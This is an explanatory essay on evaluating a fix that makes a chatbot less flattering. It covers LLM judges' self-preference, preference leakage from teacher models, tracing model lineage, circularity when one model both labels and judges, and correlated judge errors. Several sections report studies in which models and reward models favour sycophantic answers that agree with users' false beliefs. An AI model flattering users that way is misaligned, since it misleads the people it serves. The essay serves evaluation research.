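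A developer can test for self-preference by running the same check with π₀, π₁ and an unrelated model as judges. If π₀ and π₁ each favour their own answers while the unrelated judge favours neither, self-preference is a likely cause. Another possible cause is that training π₁ to be frank has made it mark down gushing answers from any source. To help distinguish the two, the developer can use Roytburg and colleagues' swap, collecting equally gushing answers from another chatbot and checking whether π₁ penalises them as much as π₀'s.

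Rewriting both versions' answers in one neutral style could help on side-effect axes such as truthfulness, if someone checks a sample for errors that the rewriting added or removed. It would not work on the target axis, because it would remove the flattery that the developer is trying to measure. The judge should also not know which version wrote an answer. Hiding this is easier than rewriting and leaves the flattery intact, but asking π₁ to review "your previous answer" reveals the author.

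Even an impartial π₀ would be a poor judge of truthfulness on questions it gets wrong. If π₁ repeats one of π₀'s false claims, π₀ will probably accept it from both versions, and the comparison will correctly show no change. But if π₁ has learned the right answer, π₀ may mark it as an error and score an improvement as a decline. Chen, Wei and colleagues advise testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task. For this check, the test should include questions on which π₀ and π₁ disagree.

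The stored UltraFeedback labels need a different precaution because GPT-4 has already assigned the scores. The developer can calculate the results twice, once with all 1,000 prompts and once without the 235 or so that include an answer by GPT-4. If the apparent effect of the fix changes by more than chance would explain, one possible reason is how GPT-4 scored its own answers, and people can relabel the pairs from those prompts.

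## Shared lineage: when the fixed model learned from the labeller

Leaving out the prompts that GPT-4 answered removes GPT-4's own writing from the check, but not its influence on the model being tested. If the less flattering chatbot, π₁, learned from GPT-4's answers or labels, it may write in ways that GPT-4 tends to score highly, so a GPT-4 judge could overrate it. This would be preference leakage, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a model that learned from the judge or from a related model.

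### How models come to be related

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, because a developer built it from the other's weights or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do. Models in the same family usually share a design and much of their training data.

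A judge can also inherit preferences from another model. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) deals with small judges that learn from a larger model's verdicts and adopt its preferences. The reward model UltraRM is related to GPT-4 in this way, because it learned from UltraFeedback's labels, which GPT-4 produced. A developer who replaces a GPT-4 judge with UltraRM therefore still has a judge related to GPT-4.

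How the fixed model learned from GPT-4 also matters. A model trained on GPT-4's written answers can copy their tone, layout and phrasing directly. If GPT-4 only chose between answers that other models wrote, the fixed model can learn GPT-4's preferences only from those choices.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labelled every answer and wrote some of them, probably including many of the chosen ones. Training on this dataset with DPO can therefore teach a model GPT-4's style as well as its judgements.

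### Two students and two judges

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback but not its answers or labels. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote new answers to all the prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each teacher's answers, starting from versions with no chat training to avoid traces of other teachers. They compared models trained on different teachers' answers on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions), using the teachers as judges.

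Let WR(A, B) be the win rate of A's student when B is the judge. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge raises its own student above that student's average under the two judges:

avg(A) = [ WR(A, A) + WR(A, B) ] / 2

avg(B) = [ WR(B, B) + WR(B, A) ] / 2

score = ½ × [ (WR(A, A) − avg(A)) / avg(A) + (WR(B, B) − avg(B)) / avg(B) ]

Suppose A's student wins 60% of comparisons when A judges and 50% when B judges, with no ties. Its average win rate is 55%, so its win rate under A is 5/55, or 9.1%, above its average. B's student then wins 40% under A and 50% under B, for an average of 45%, so its win rate under B is 5/45, or 11.1%, above its average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, about 10%.

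When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score is roughly the gap between the two judges in percentage points. If the score is 10% and both judges are equally biased, each judge's bias accounts for about five points of the gap.

Because both judges compare the same answers, a better student will win more often under both, and its advantage mostly cancels out of the score. But the score includes no outside standard of quality. If GPT-4o favours detail and Gemini favours brevity, and each one's student learns the same preference, the score will be positive even if both preferences are reasonable. A score near zero can also mean that the two judges share a bias.

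Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most relative to the majority human verdict, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement is bias.

### How much leakage the study found

The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge.

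| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The paper's best-known figure, 23.6%, comes from the pair of teachers with the most leakage. The average over all six pairs is 9.8% for Mistral students and 13.2% for Qwen students. Every pair that includes Gemini scores above 10%, while Llama shows clear leakage only when paired with Gemini. A developer therefore can't assume that every related judge inflates scores by the same amount.

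Repeating the Mistral experiments gave similar scores, but rewording the judges' instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%. The score also tended to fall slowly as students got larger. With the same two teachers, it was 31.8% for a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters and 25.6% for one with 14 billion. None of the students was larger, so the study gives little idea of how much leakage to expect in a frontier model.

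Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a public leaderboard. Three Vicuna models trained on GPT-series outputs ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. With only three models on a list of 41, such a small difference could easily be chance.

### Closer and more distant relatives

The researchers ran most of their further experiments on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They varied how the student was connected to the judge:

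| What the student learned from | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers by the judge | 23.6% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Answers by a model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| Answers by a model in the judge's family but another series | 2.8% |
| The judge's verdicts on pairs of answers, through DPO | 5.2% |
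| Four of the judge's answers, shown as examples without training | −2.7% |

In the inheritance experiments, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o wrote new answers, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on those answers. Most of the leakage remained after this step. A developer could therefore pass on GPT-4o's style to π₁ without using GPT-4o, by training π₁ on answers from a small open model that had learned from it.

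In the family experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the answers, but other models judged. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lower score may partly reflect weaker judges, since a judge that picks at random shows no leakage, so it would be risky to conclude that an older model from the same family is an impartial judge.

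Diluting the teacher's answers with other data also reduced leakage less than a developer might hope. Li and colleagues mixed them with human-written answers or with answers from many models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

### Learning from answers and learning from verdicts

The most relevant comparison for preference labels comes from Li and colleagues' DPO experiment. They first fine-tuned the student on human-written conversations. They then had each teacher choose the better of two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and trained the student on those choices. Leakage was 5.2%, less than a quarter of the 23.6% found when the student learned from the teacher's written answers.

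If both judges are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means each adds about 12 points to its own student's win rate, and 5.2% means each adds less than three. On the developer's 1,000 held-out prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about three points. Leakage from written answers could therefore make π₁ look clearly better when the two models are equally good, while leakage from verdicts might be too small to distinguish from chance.

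The 5.2% is uncertain. It is the average of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval, and pairs of teachers with no apparent leakage score up to three or four points above or below zero. The two training methods also differ in more than what the teacher supplied. DPO keeps the student close to its starting point, so it may have changed the student less overall. A fairer test would compare students that had improved by the same amount.

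Verdicts can also pass on a preference much more strongly if the student trains on them for long enough. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote all its own training answers and received only scores. The evaluator raised or lowered a score by 5% of the scale depending on a harmless feature, such as the style of quotation marks. When the researchers planted one such preference at a time, use of the favoured alternative rose by 18 to 65 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, depending on the test, and by 6 to 12 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of problems the models solved hardly changed.

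The researchers planted these preferences deliberately and measured the student's habits, not score inflation. But the labeller's accidental preferences could spread in the same way. If GPT-4 gives slightly higher scores to answers that end with encouragement, reinforcement learning on those scores could make this a strong habit in π₁, and a GPT-4 judge would then reward that habit.

Real training often combines written answers and verdicts, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on UltraFeedback prompts in several rounds. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each prompt, rated it alongside the student's own attempts, and also judged the result. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, 62% of this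 gain remained. For Mistral 7B, 82% of its gain remained when Mistral Large 2 did the rating.

So most of the gain didn't depend on using the same model as rater and judge. For the Llama student, the missing 38% of the gain is about five points of win rate. Some of this could be leakage, but GPT-4o may also have been a better teacher. Having an unrelated model judge both versions of the student would help separate the two explanations. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only once and list leakage among their caveats.

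### What the judges respond to

Judges may favour their own answers partly because they recognise them, but recognition doesn't seem to explain leakage. When Li and colleagues asked each judge to identify its student's answers, accuracy was 41% to 53% on single answers and 30% to 52% on pairs, no better than guessing. The students' writing does carry traces of their teachers, though. A small text classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

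To find out which traces matter, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, format or wording. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with style removed, 9.8% with format removed and 11.2% with wording removed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Style and format seem to contribute, but much of the leakage remained. Some of the reduction may also have come from the rewriting itself, since the same model rewrote both students' answers.

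Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and higher on open-ended tasks such as writing. So in the flattery example, leakage is more likely to affect a GPT-4 judge's assessment of whether π₁ responds helpfully to a short story than its assessment of whether π₁ solves an equation correctly.

### Attempts to correct the judge

Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labelled pairs that included answers by students of GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured the judge's remaining bias with an "error bias":

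error bias = (share of the favoured model's losses that the judge calls wins) − (share of its wins that the judge calls losses)

Error bias is the share of the favoured model's losses that the judge wrongly counts as wins, minus the share of its wins that the judge wrongly counts as losses. People decide which answers really won or lost. For example, if the judge wrongly awards the model 30 of its 100 losses and wrongly denies it 12 of its 100 wins, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that errs at the same rate in both directions has an error bias of zero.

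| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having it reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Applying one correction to all its verdicts | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration helped much. It estimates the judge's bias on similar held-out examples and adjusts each verdict accordingly. A single correction for all questions may have failed because the bias varies by type of question. Paraphrasing didn't help either. Rewriting had brought the scores of GPT-4o's and Gemini's students closer together, but two judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

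These results are preliminary, and it isn't entirely clear which bias they measure. The appendix describes each pair as one answer by GPT-4 and one by its student. If that description is right, some of the error bias would be GPT-4's preference for its own answers rather than leakage.

### Tests with newer models

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Claude favours models trained on Claude's writing, and found no consistent sign of it. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 training conversations for a dental hygiene coach. They trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of these, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the results on seven qualities. If Claude had this bias, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training sets grew. This happened clearly in only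 three of 14 comparisons, and the opposite happened in six. No quality showed the expected pattern in both trained models.

This is encouraging, but the test would miss any leakage that was complete after 1,000 examples. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), just 32 of a teacher's answers left a statistical trace strong enough to identify the teacher. DeShong and colleagues also used a judge from the same series as the teacher, not the teacher itself, so the earlier results would predict a fairly small effect. An untrained version of each student, scored by the same judges, would have been a better baseline.

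Evidence of bias within model families is stronger. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compare answers to 194 prompts, with no judge scoring its own answers. Counting how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others is an obvious but unreliable way to measure bias, because the result mostly reflects which family writes best. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all.

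Awuni and colleagues instead held the answer's family fixed and compared judges, asking, for example, whether Yi's answers did better with the Yi judge than with the other three. By this measure, all four families showed a bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of this family bias. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per word to text from their own family as to text from other families. Controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found similar bias among models that handle images. Qwen-based models tended to favour each other, and LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which use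 much of its training process.

### What cancels out before and after a fix

None of these studies measured how much leakage distorts a comparison of one model before and after a behavioural fix, so their scores don't estimate the error in the developer's check. Because π₀ and π₁ share most of their training, any bonus the labeller gives for shared lineage should largely cancel out, as with self-preference, unless the fix makes π₁'s writing much less familiar to the labeller. The main concern is what π₁ learned during the fix.

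Suppose the developer trained π₁ on frank answers written by GPT-4. Along with frankness, π₁ could learn GPT-4's layout and tone. If π₁'s advice also became slightly worse, a GPT-4 judge might still score it higher on helpfulness, and this leakage would hide the side effect.

The bias can also go the other way. If π₀ learned its chat style from GPT-4 and people wrote the frank answers for the fix, π₁ may lose a bonus that π₀ keeps. In both cases, a developer needs to know where the data for the fix came from and which models shaped π₀.

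### Why lineage is hard to trace

A developer usually knows which dataset it used for a fix, but often not which models helped make that dataset or which models those models learned from. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that traces these links through papers, code and dataset descriptions. For four well-documented model releases, it found 1,060 links that a second model could verify against the sources. Some chains were eight steps long, and the original developers had not known about some of the links.

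For example, the main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research model, says that OpenAI models generated the training data, but the appendix mentions data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Qwen3-32B helped generate the preference pairs for Olmo 3 and also judged answers during its reinforcement learning. A developer who used Qwen3-32B to check a fix to Olmo 3 would be relying on a judge that had already influenced Olmo 3's training twice.

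In a wider count of 1,654 links, only 28 involved building one model from another's weights, while 350 involved a model generating, filtering or otherwise processing training data. Tools that compare weights would miss most of these connections. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests such tools, counts a student model that learned only from another model's outputs as unrelated to it. ModSleuth, by contrast, finds only what developers disclose, and Adhikesaven and colleagues describe its results as a lower bound.

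When developers disclose nothing, a model's behaviour can still give clues. Rawat and colleagues compare a model with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measure how much more probable the later version finds that teacher's answers:

trace of teacher T = average of [ log π₁(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ] over T's answers

Each log-probability is averaged over the words or parts of words in an answer, so that long answers don't dominate. The teacher with the largest trace is the most likely source. With four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one almost perfectly for 19 students that the researchers had trained. An outside auditor with access to both versions of the flattery chatbot could run the same test.

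It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. Accuracy was 83% for new students of familiar teachers, but only 61% when the teacher was also new. The method failed completely on students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Many commercial models hide their reasoning. Because the test looks for a teacher's text, it also isn't designed to detect a model that learned only from verdicts.

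These traces can survive further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined 12 models that other developers had built from two students of DeepSeek-R1, and all 12 still showed signs of R1's influence.

Two apparently unrelated models may share a teacher. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier version of QwQ, though they caution that this evidence is preliminary. They reached no firm conclusion about OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS because they had no suitable earlier version to compare it with. A developer who picks judges from three different companies may therefore get judges that share some preferences, and have no reliable way to find out.

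## Circularity: whether the check can still count against the fix

Developers often can't find out which models shaped a fix, so it matters how much harm a check can miss when the same source shaped the fix and judged it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this problem circularity and give an example from search engines. BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator defines the relevant documents as the ten that BM25 ranks highest, BM25 gets a perfect score, however poor those documents are.

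Applied to a behavioural fix, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A check is evidence that a fix did no harm only if the check would probably have come out differently had the fix done harm.
2. When one source both shapes a fix and judges it, the verdict may track agreement with that source instead of harm.
3. A good verdict from such a check is therefore weak evidence that the fix is safe.

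### How much a pass is worth

The idea that a test must be able to fail comes from the philosophy of statistics, where the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls it the severity requirement. As *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) explains, data support a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the same standard to software that is meant to predict one thing but may be predicting another. Its test is meant to detect when software does this, with high probability.

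A pass is weaker evidence that a fix is harmless when the judge seldom fails a fix. Suppose that 30% of fixes for flattery make a chatbot less helpful, and that an independent judge passes 90% of the harmless fixes and 20% of the harmful ones. A pass then raises the probability that a fix is harmless from 70% to 91%. A judge that also shaped the fixes might pass 95% of the harmless ones and 80% of the harmful ones, and its pass would raise the probability only to 73%. A fail from this second judge would still be informative, raising the probability of harm from 30% to 63%, but the judge would fail only about 10% of fixes.

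*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that when one language model judges another's text, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can remove the circularity. But the value of a pass depends on how often the judge passes harmful fixes, which can be measured with human labels. A judge that shaped the fix and still caught 80% of the harmful versions would be as useful as the independent one. The paper's claim is more convincing when only other models are used to calibrate the judge, since they may miss the same harm.

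### Three replies

One reply is that a judge's bias cancels out because the judge scores both versions of the chatbot:

measured change = true change + (bias towards π₁ − bias towards π₀)

The bracket is zero if the fix doesn't affect the bias, as with a judge that is equally strict with everyone. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show why this condition can fail even for factual questions. They used one model's answers to a multiple-choice exam as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. The bias therefore depends on accuracy, which a truthfulness check is meant to measure.

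Suppose the fix makes π₁ wrong on 100 questions that π₀ got right, and the judge answers 80 of them correctly. On those 80, it marks π₀ right and π₁ wrong. On the other 20, the judge's own answer is wrong, so it marks π₀ wrong, and marks π₁ right if π₁ gives the same wrong answer. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so π₁ should match the judge on about 12 of the 20. The judged score falls from 80 to about 12, a loss of about 68 when the real loss is 100. The check still detects the damage, but understates it by about a third.

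Another reply is that some axes leave little room for taste. Cui and colleagues tested UltraLM-13B before and after training on 11 question-answering benchmarks with fixed correct answers. The average score rose from 63.3% to 64.3%, while the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 85.0% to 83.5%. GPT-4 didn't influence the marking, so the results could have counted against the training. This reply works when there is an answer key, but not when a judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, or when the question is one an answer key can't settle, such as whether a comment on a short story is helpful.

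The source of the labels may also be right. If GPT-4 judges helpfulness correctly, a model that learned GPT-4's standard has become more helpful, and GPT-4's labels should reflect that. Dietz and colleagues tested something similar with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant documents are to a query. When they used it to re-rank the results of search systems from a 2024 competition, the rankings improved according to human assessors, so Umbrela's ratings contained information about quality.

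Using Umbrela again to judge the re-ranked results was much less successful. Its ratings and the human assessors' ratings disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's ratings, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones. So a source can improve a system and still give poor ratings of the result. Similarly, GPT-4's labels could make π₁ better while GPT-4's verdict overstates the improvement.

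### A labeller that rewards flattery

In the examples so far, the judge is biased towards the fix. A labeller that rewards flattery would be biased against a fix for flattery, and there is some evidence that UltraFeedback's reward model rewards flattery. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had an open chatbot comment on 300 poems three times each, once after a neutral request, once after saying the user liked the poem, and once after saying the user disliked it. A chatbot that doesn't flatter should be about equally positive each time.

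The researchers then generated up to 32 comments for each request and kept the one that UltraRM scored highest. The more comments they generated, the more closely the highest-scoring one followed the user's opinion. The trend reversed when they subtracted a flattery score derived from UltraRM's internal activations. Commenting on a poem is very similar to commenting on a short story, so UltraRM would be a risky judge of whether π₁ is still helpful. But UltraRM was also trained on three sets of human preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's labels caused the problem.

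Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when choosing the best-scoring answer makes a model more sycophantic. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let U be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. If the model generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, then

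change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to rank higher. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the false belief, and that these have an average rank of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the rest. Choosing the better of two answers raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 60%. If only 5% of the answers agree and the gap in rank is the same, the rate rises only to about 7%. A small bias in the reward therefore does most damage when the model could easily go either way.

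To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model can therefore favour correcting answers on most questions and agreeing answers on many others, so its average score across questions is a poor guide to how it will score a particular fix.

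Shapira and colleagues blame the preferences of human raters and suggest that their analysis supports feedback from models or explicit rules. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give reasons to doubt both points. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

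The same researchers showed that AI feedback can produce flattery too. They asked a Claude model to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and separately with a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time under the original rubrics and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and was still growing at the end.

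A three-point gap is modest, and the researchers searched for values likely to cause it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding rubric can reward flattery, not that most do. However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges preferred sycophantic answers more strongly than people did, so replacing human raters with a model is not a safe way to avoid the bias.

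Preference data may not be where most flattery comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This evidence is strong for those models, but much of their earlier training data came from other models, which may have passed on flattery from their own preference training.

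But a check can go wrong even if preference labels add little flattery during training. The same paper found that the chosen answers in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones for all three models. A judge with those preferences will score π₁ lower for being frank, so a fix that works can look like a loss of helpfulness. If the scores show no loss, that is more reassuring than usual, because π₁ scored as well as π₀ despite the penalty.

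### A fix that removes a style the labeller likes

Less flattering answers may also be shorter, plainer or more specific, and a judge may prefer or dislike any of these traits. AI labels favour length and formatting a little more than experts' labels do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested such preferences by changing one feature of an answer at a time and comparing models' choices with people's. Reward models differed most from people over vague answers and jargon, by more than 50% on the paper's measure, and least over structured formatting, by about 15%. AI judges differed most from people over length and vagueness.

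A bias toward vague answers would be a particular problem in the flattery example. Praise for a mediocre story is usually vague ("a vivid and moving piece"), while useful criticism is specific ("the last page repeats the first"). A judge with this bias may mark π₁ down for the comments a writer could use. The bias won't cancel out between π₀ and π₁, because the fix changes how vague the answers are.

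The developer can estimate the penalty by removing only the vague praise from some of π₀'s answers and having the judge compare the edited answers with the originals. If the edited answers win only 42% of the time, a win rate of 43% for π₁ is no evidence that its advice got worse. People should check the edited answers too, because some writers may find a warm opening helpful.

The same preference could also hide harm. A model trained not to gush might learn to avoid giving an opinion and tell the writer that "different readers will respond to this in different ways", which isn't flattery but is nearly useless. A judge that favours vague answers could rate this one as highly as the old praise, and the fix would appear to have worked without side effects. To know which of these errors to expect, the developer needs to know what the judge favours and how the fix changed the answers, not just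 that the check is circular.

### UltraFeedback's own loop

The UltraFeedback project used GPT-4 both to label the training data and to judge the trained model. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, on GPT-4's labels, then used it to train UltraLM-13B in 80 rounds of 512 answers each. GPT-4 then compared the trained model with older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts. By GPT-4's judgments, training raised the average win rate from 52.9% to 69.7%.

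The researchers also had three people judge a sample of the same comparisons, and took the majority verdict. After dropping the pairs on which all three disagreed, they had 266 left. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from a different company, for verdicts as well. The table gives the trained model's results as percentages:

| Result | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval: wins | 83.9 | 95.1 | 78.5 |
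| Evol-Instruct: wins | 57.1 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
| Evol-Instruct: ties | 8.8 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| Evol-Instruct: losses | 34.1 | 39.0 | 14.3 |
| UltraChat: wins | 61.0 | 73.5 | 46.3 |
| UltraChat: ties | 17.1 | 6.8 | 19.5 |
| UltraChat: losses | 21.9 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Average wins | 67.3 | 76.1 | 64.3 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the human verdicts are mostly consistent with GPT-4's, but the averages, 67.3% and 64.3%, are close because two large differences nearly cancel out. GPT-4 scored the trained model 14.7 points higher than people did on UltraChat and 11.0 points lower on Evol-Instruct. A developer who looked only at the averages would have missed both errors.

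The samples are small. The percentages fit 93 pairs from AlpacaEval, 91 from Evol-Instruct and 82 from UltraChat, so GPT-4 counted 12 more wins than people did on UltraChat and 10 fewer on Evol-Instruct. If GPT-4 and the people disagreed on 30 pairs in each set about whether the model had won, the disagreements would split 21 to 9 on UltraChat and 20 to 10 on Evol-Instruct. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 23 tries for UltraChat and once in ten for Evol-Instruct, so neither difference is conclusive.

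On UltraChat, GPT-4 overrated a model that had learned from its labels, as the circularity argument predicts. The opposite happened on Evol-Instruct. On reasoning tasks, where GPT-4 and people disagreed most, GPT-4 gave the trained model more losses than people did. The expert's check of the correct answers gave the model 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, close to the human verdicts. These percentages all match fractions of 19, so the check may have covered as few as 19 questions, but GPT-4 clearly didn't favour the trained model everywhere.

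Claude 3's verdicts also make it harder to attribute GPT-4's disagreement with people to its role as labeller. Claude 3 gave the trained model a higher average than GPT-4 did, partly because it rarely called a tie. If ties count as half a win, the model scores 69.5% on UltraChat when judged by GPT-4, 76.9% by Claude 3 and 56.1% by people. On Evol-Instruct, the corresponding scores are 61.5%, 60.3% and 76.9%. Both AI judges therefore rated the model higher than people did on UltraChat and lower on Evol-Instruct. Claude 3's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 91 or 82, so it may have judged a somewhat different sample. But if the pattern is real, the two AI judges have similar preferences, and a developer who replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 would have got much the same errors.

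As judged by GPT-4, UltraLM-13B's win rate on UltraChat rose from 38.2% before the training to 64.9% after it. Human judges gave the trained model a win rate of 46.3% on the smaller sample, but they didn't judge the original model. Their judgments support the claim that the trained model was good, but can't show how much the training improved it or whether it made anything worse.

### Unrelated judges with the same blind spots

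If GPT-4 and Claude 3 can make the same errors, choosing a judge from a different company doesn't make a check independent. Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. The 60% agreement on wrong answers in the earlier example comes from an exam leaderboard where guessing would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, agreement was 42%, where guessing would have produced 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The strongest available judges may therefore be the most likely to share a mistake.

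A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason well independently, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

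Shared errors can reverse the result of a check. In the earlier example, the fix damaged π₁ on 100 questions, and the judge had the right answer to 80 of them. Suppose instead that the judge has the same training gaps as π₁ and has the right answer to only 30. It marks π₀ right on those 30. On about 42 of the other 70, π₁ gives the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge marks it right. The judged score rises from 30 to about 42, and the check shows an improvement even though π₁ is now wrong on all 100 questions.

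More judges help less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × φ )

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

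Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of people, and people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. But groups of human raters were worth more than twice as many independent votes as the panel of models on the same items, and in a separate test with pairs of chatbot answers, nine judges were again worth about two independent votes. A developer should therefore not treat a unanimous panel as nine separate confirmations that a fix did no harm.

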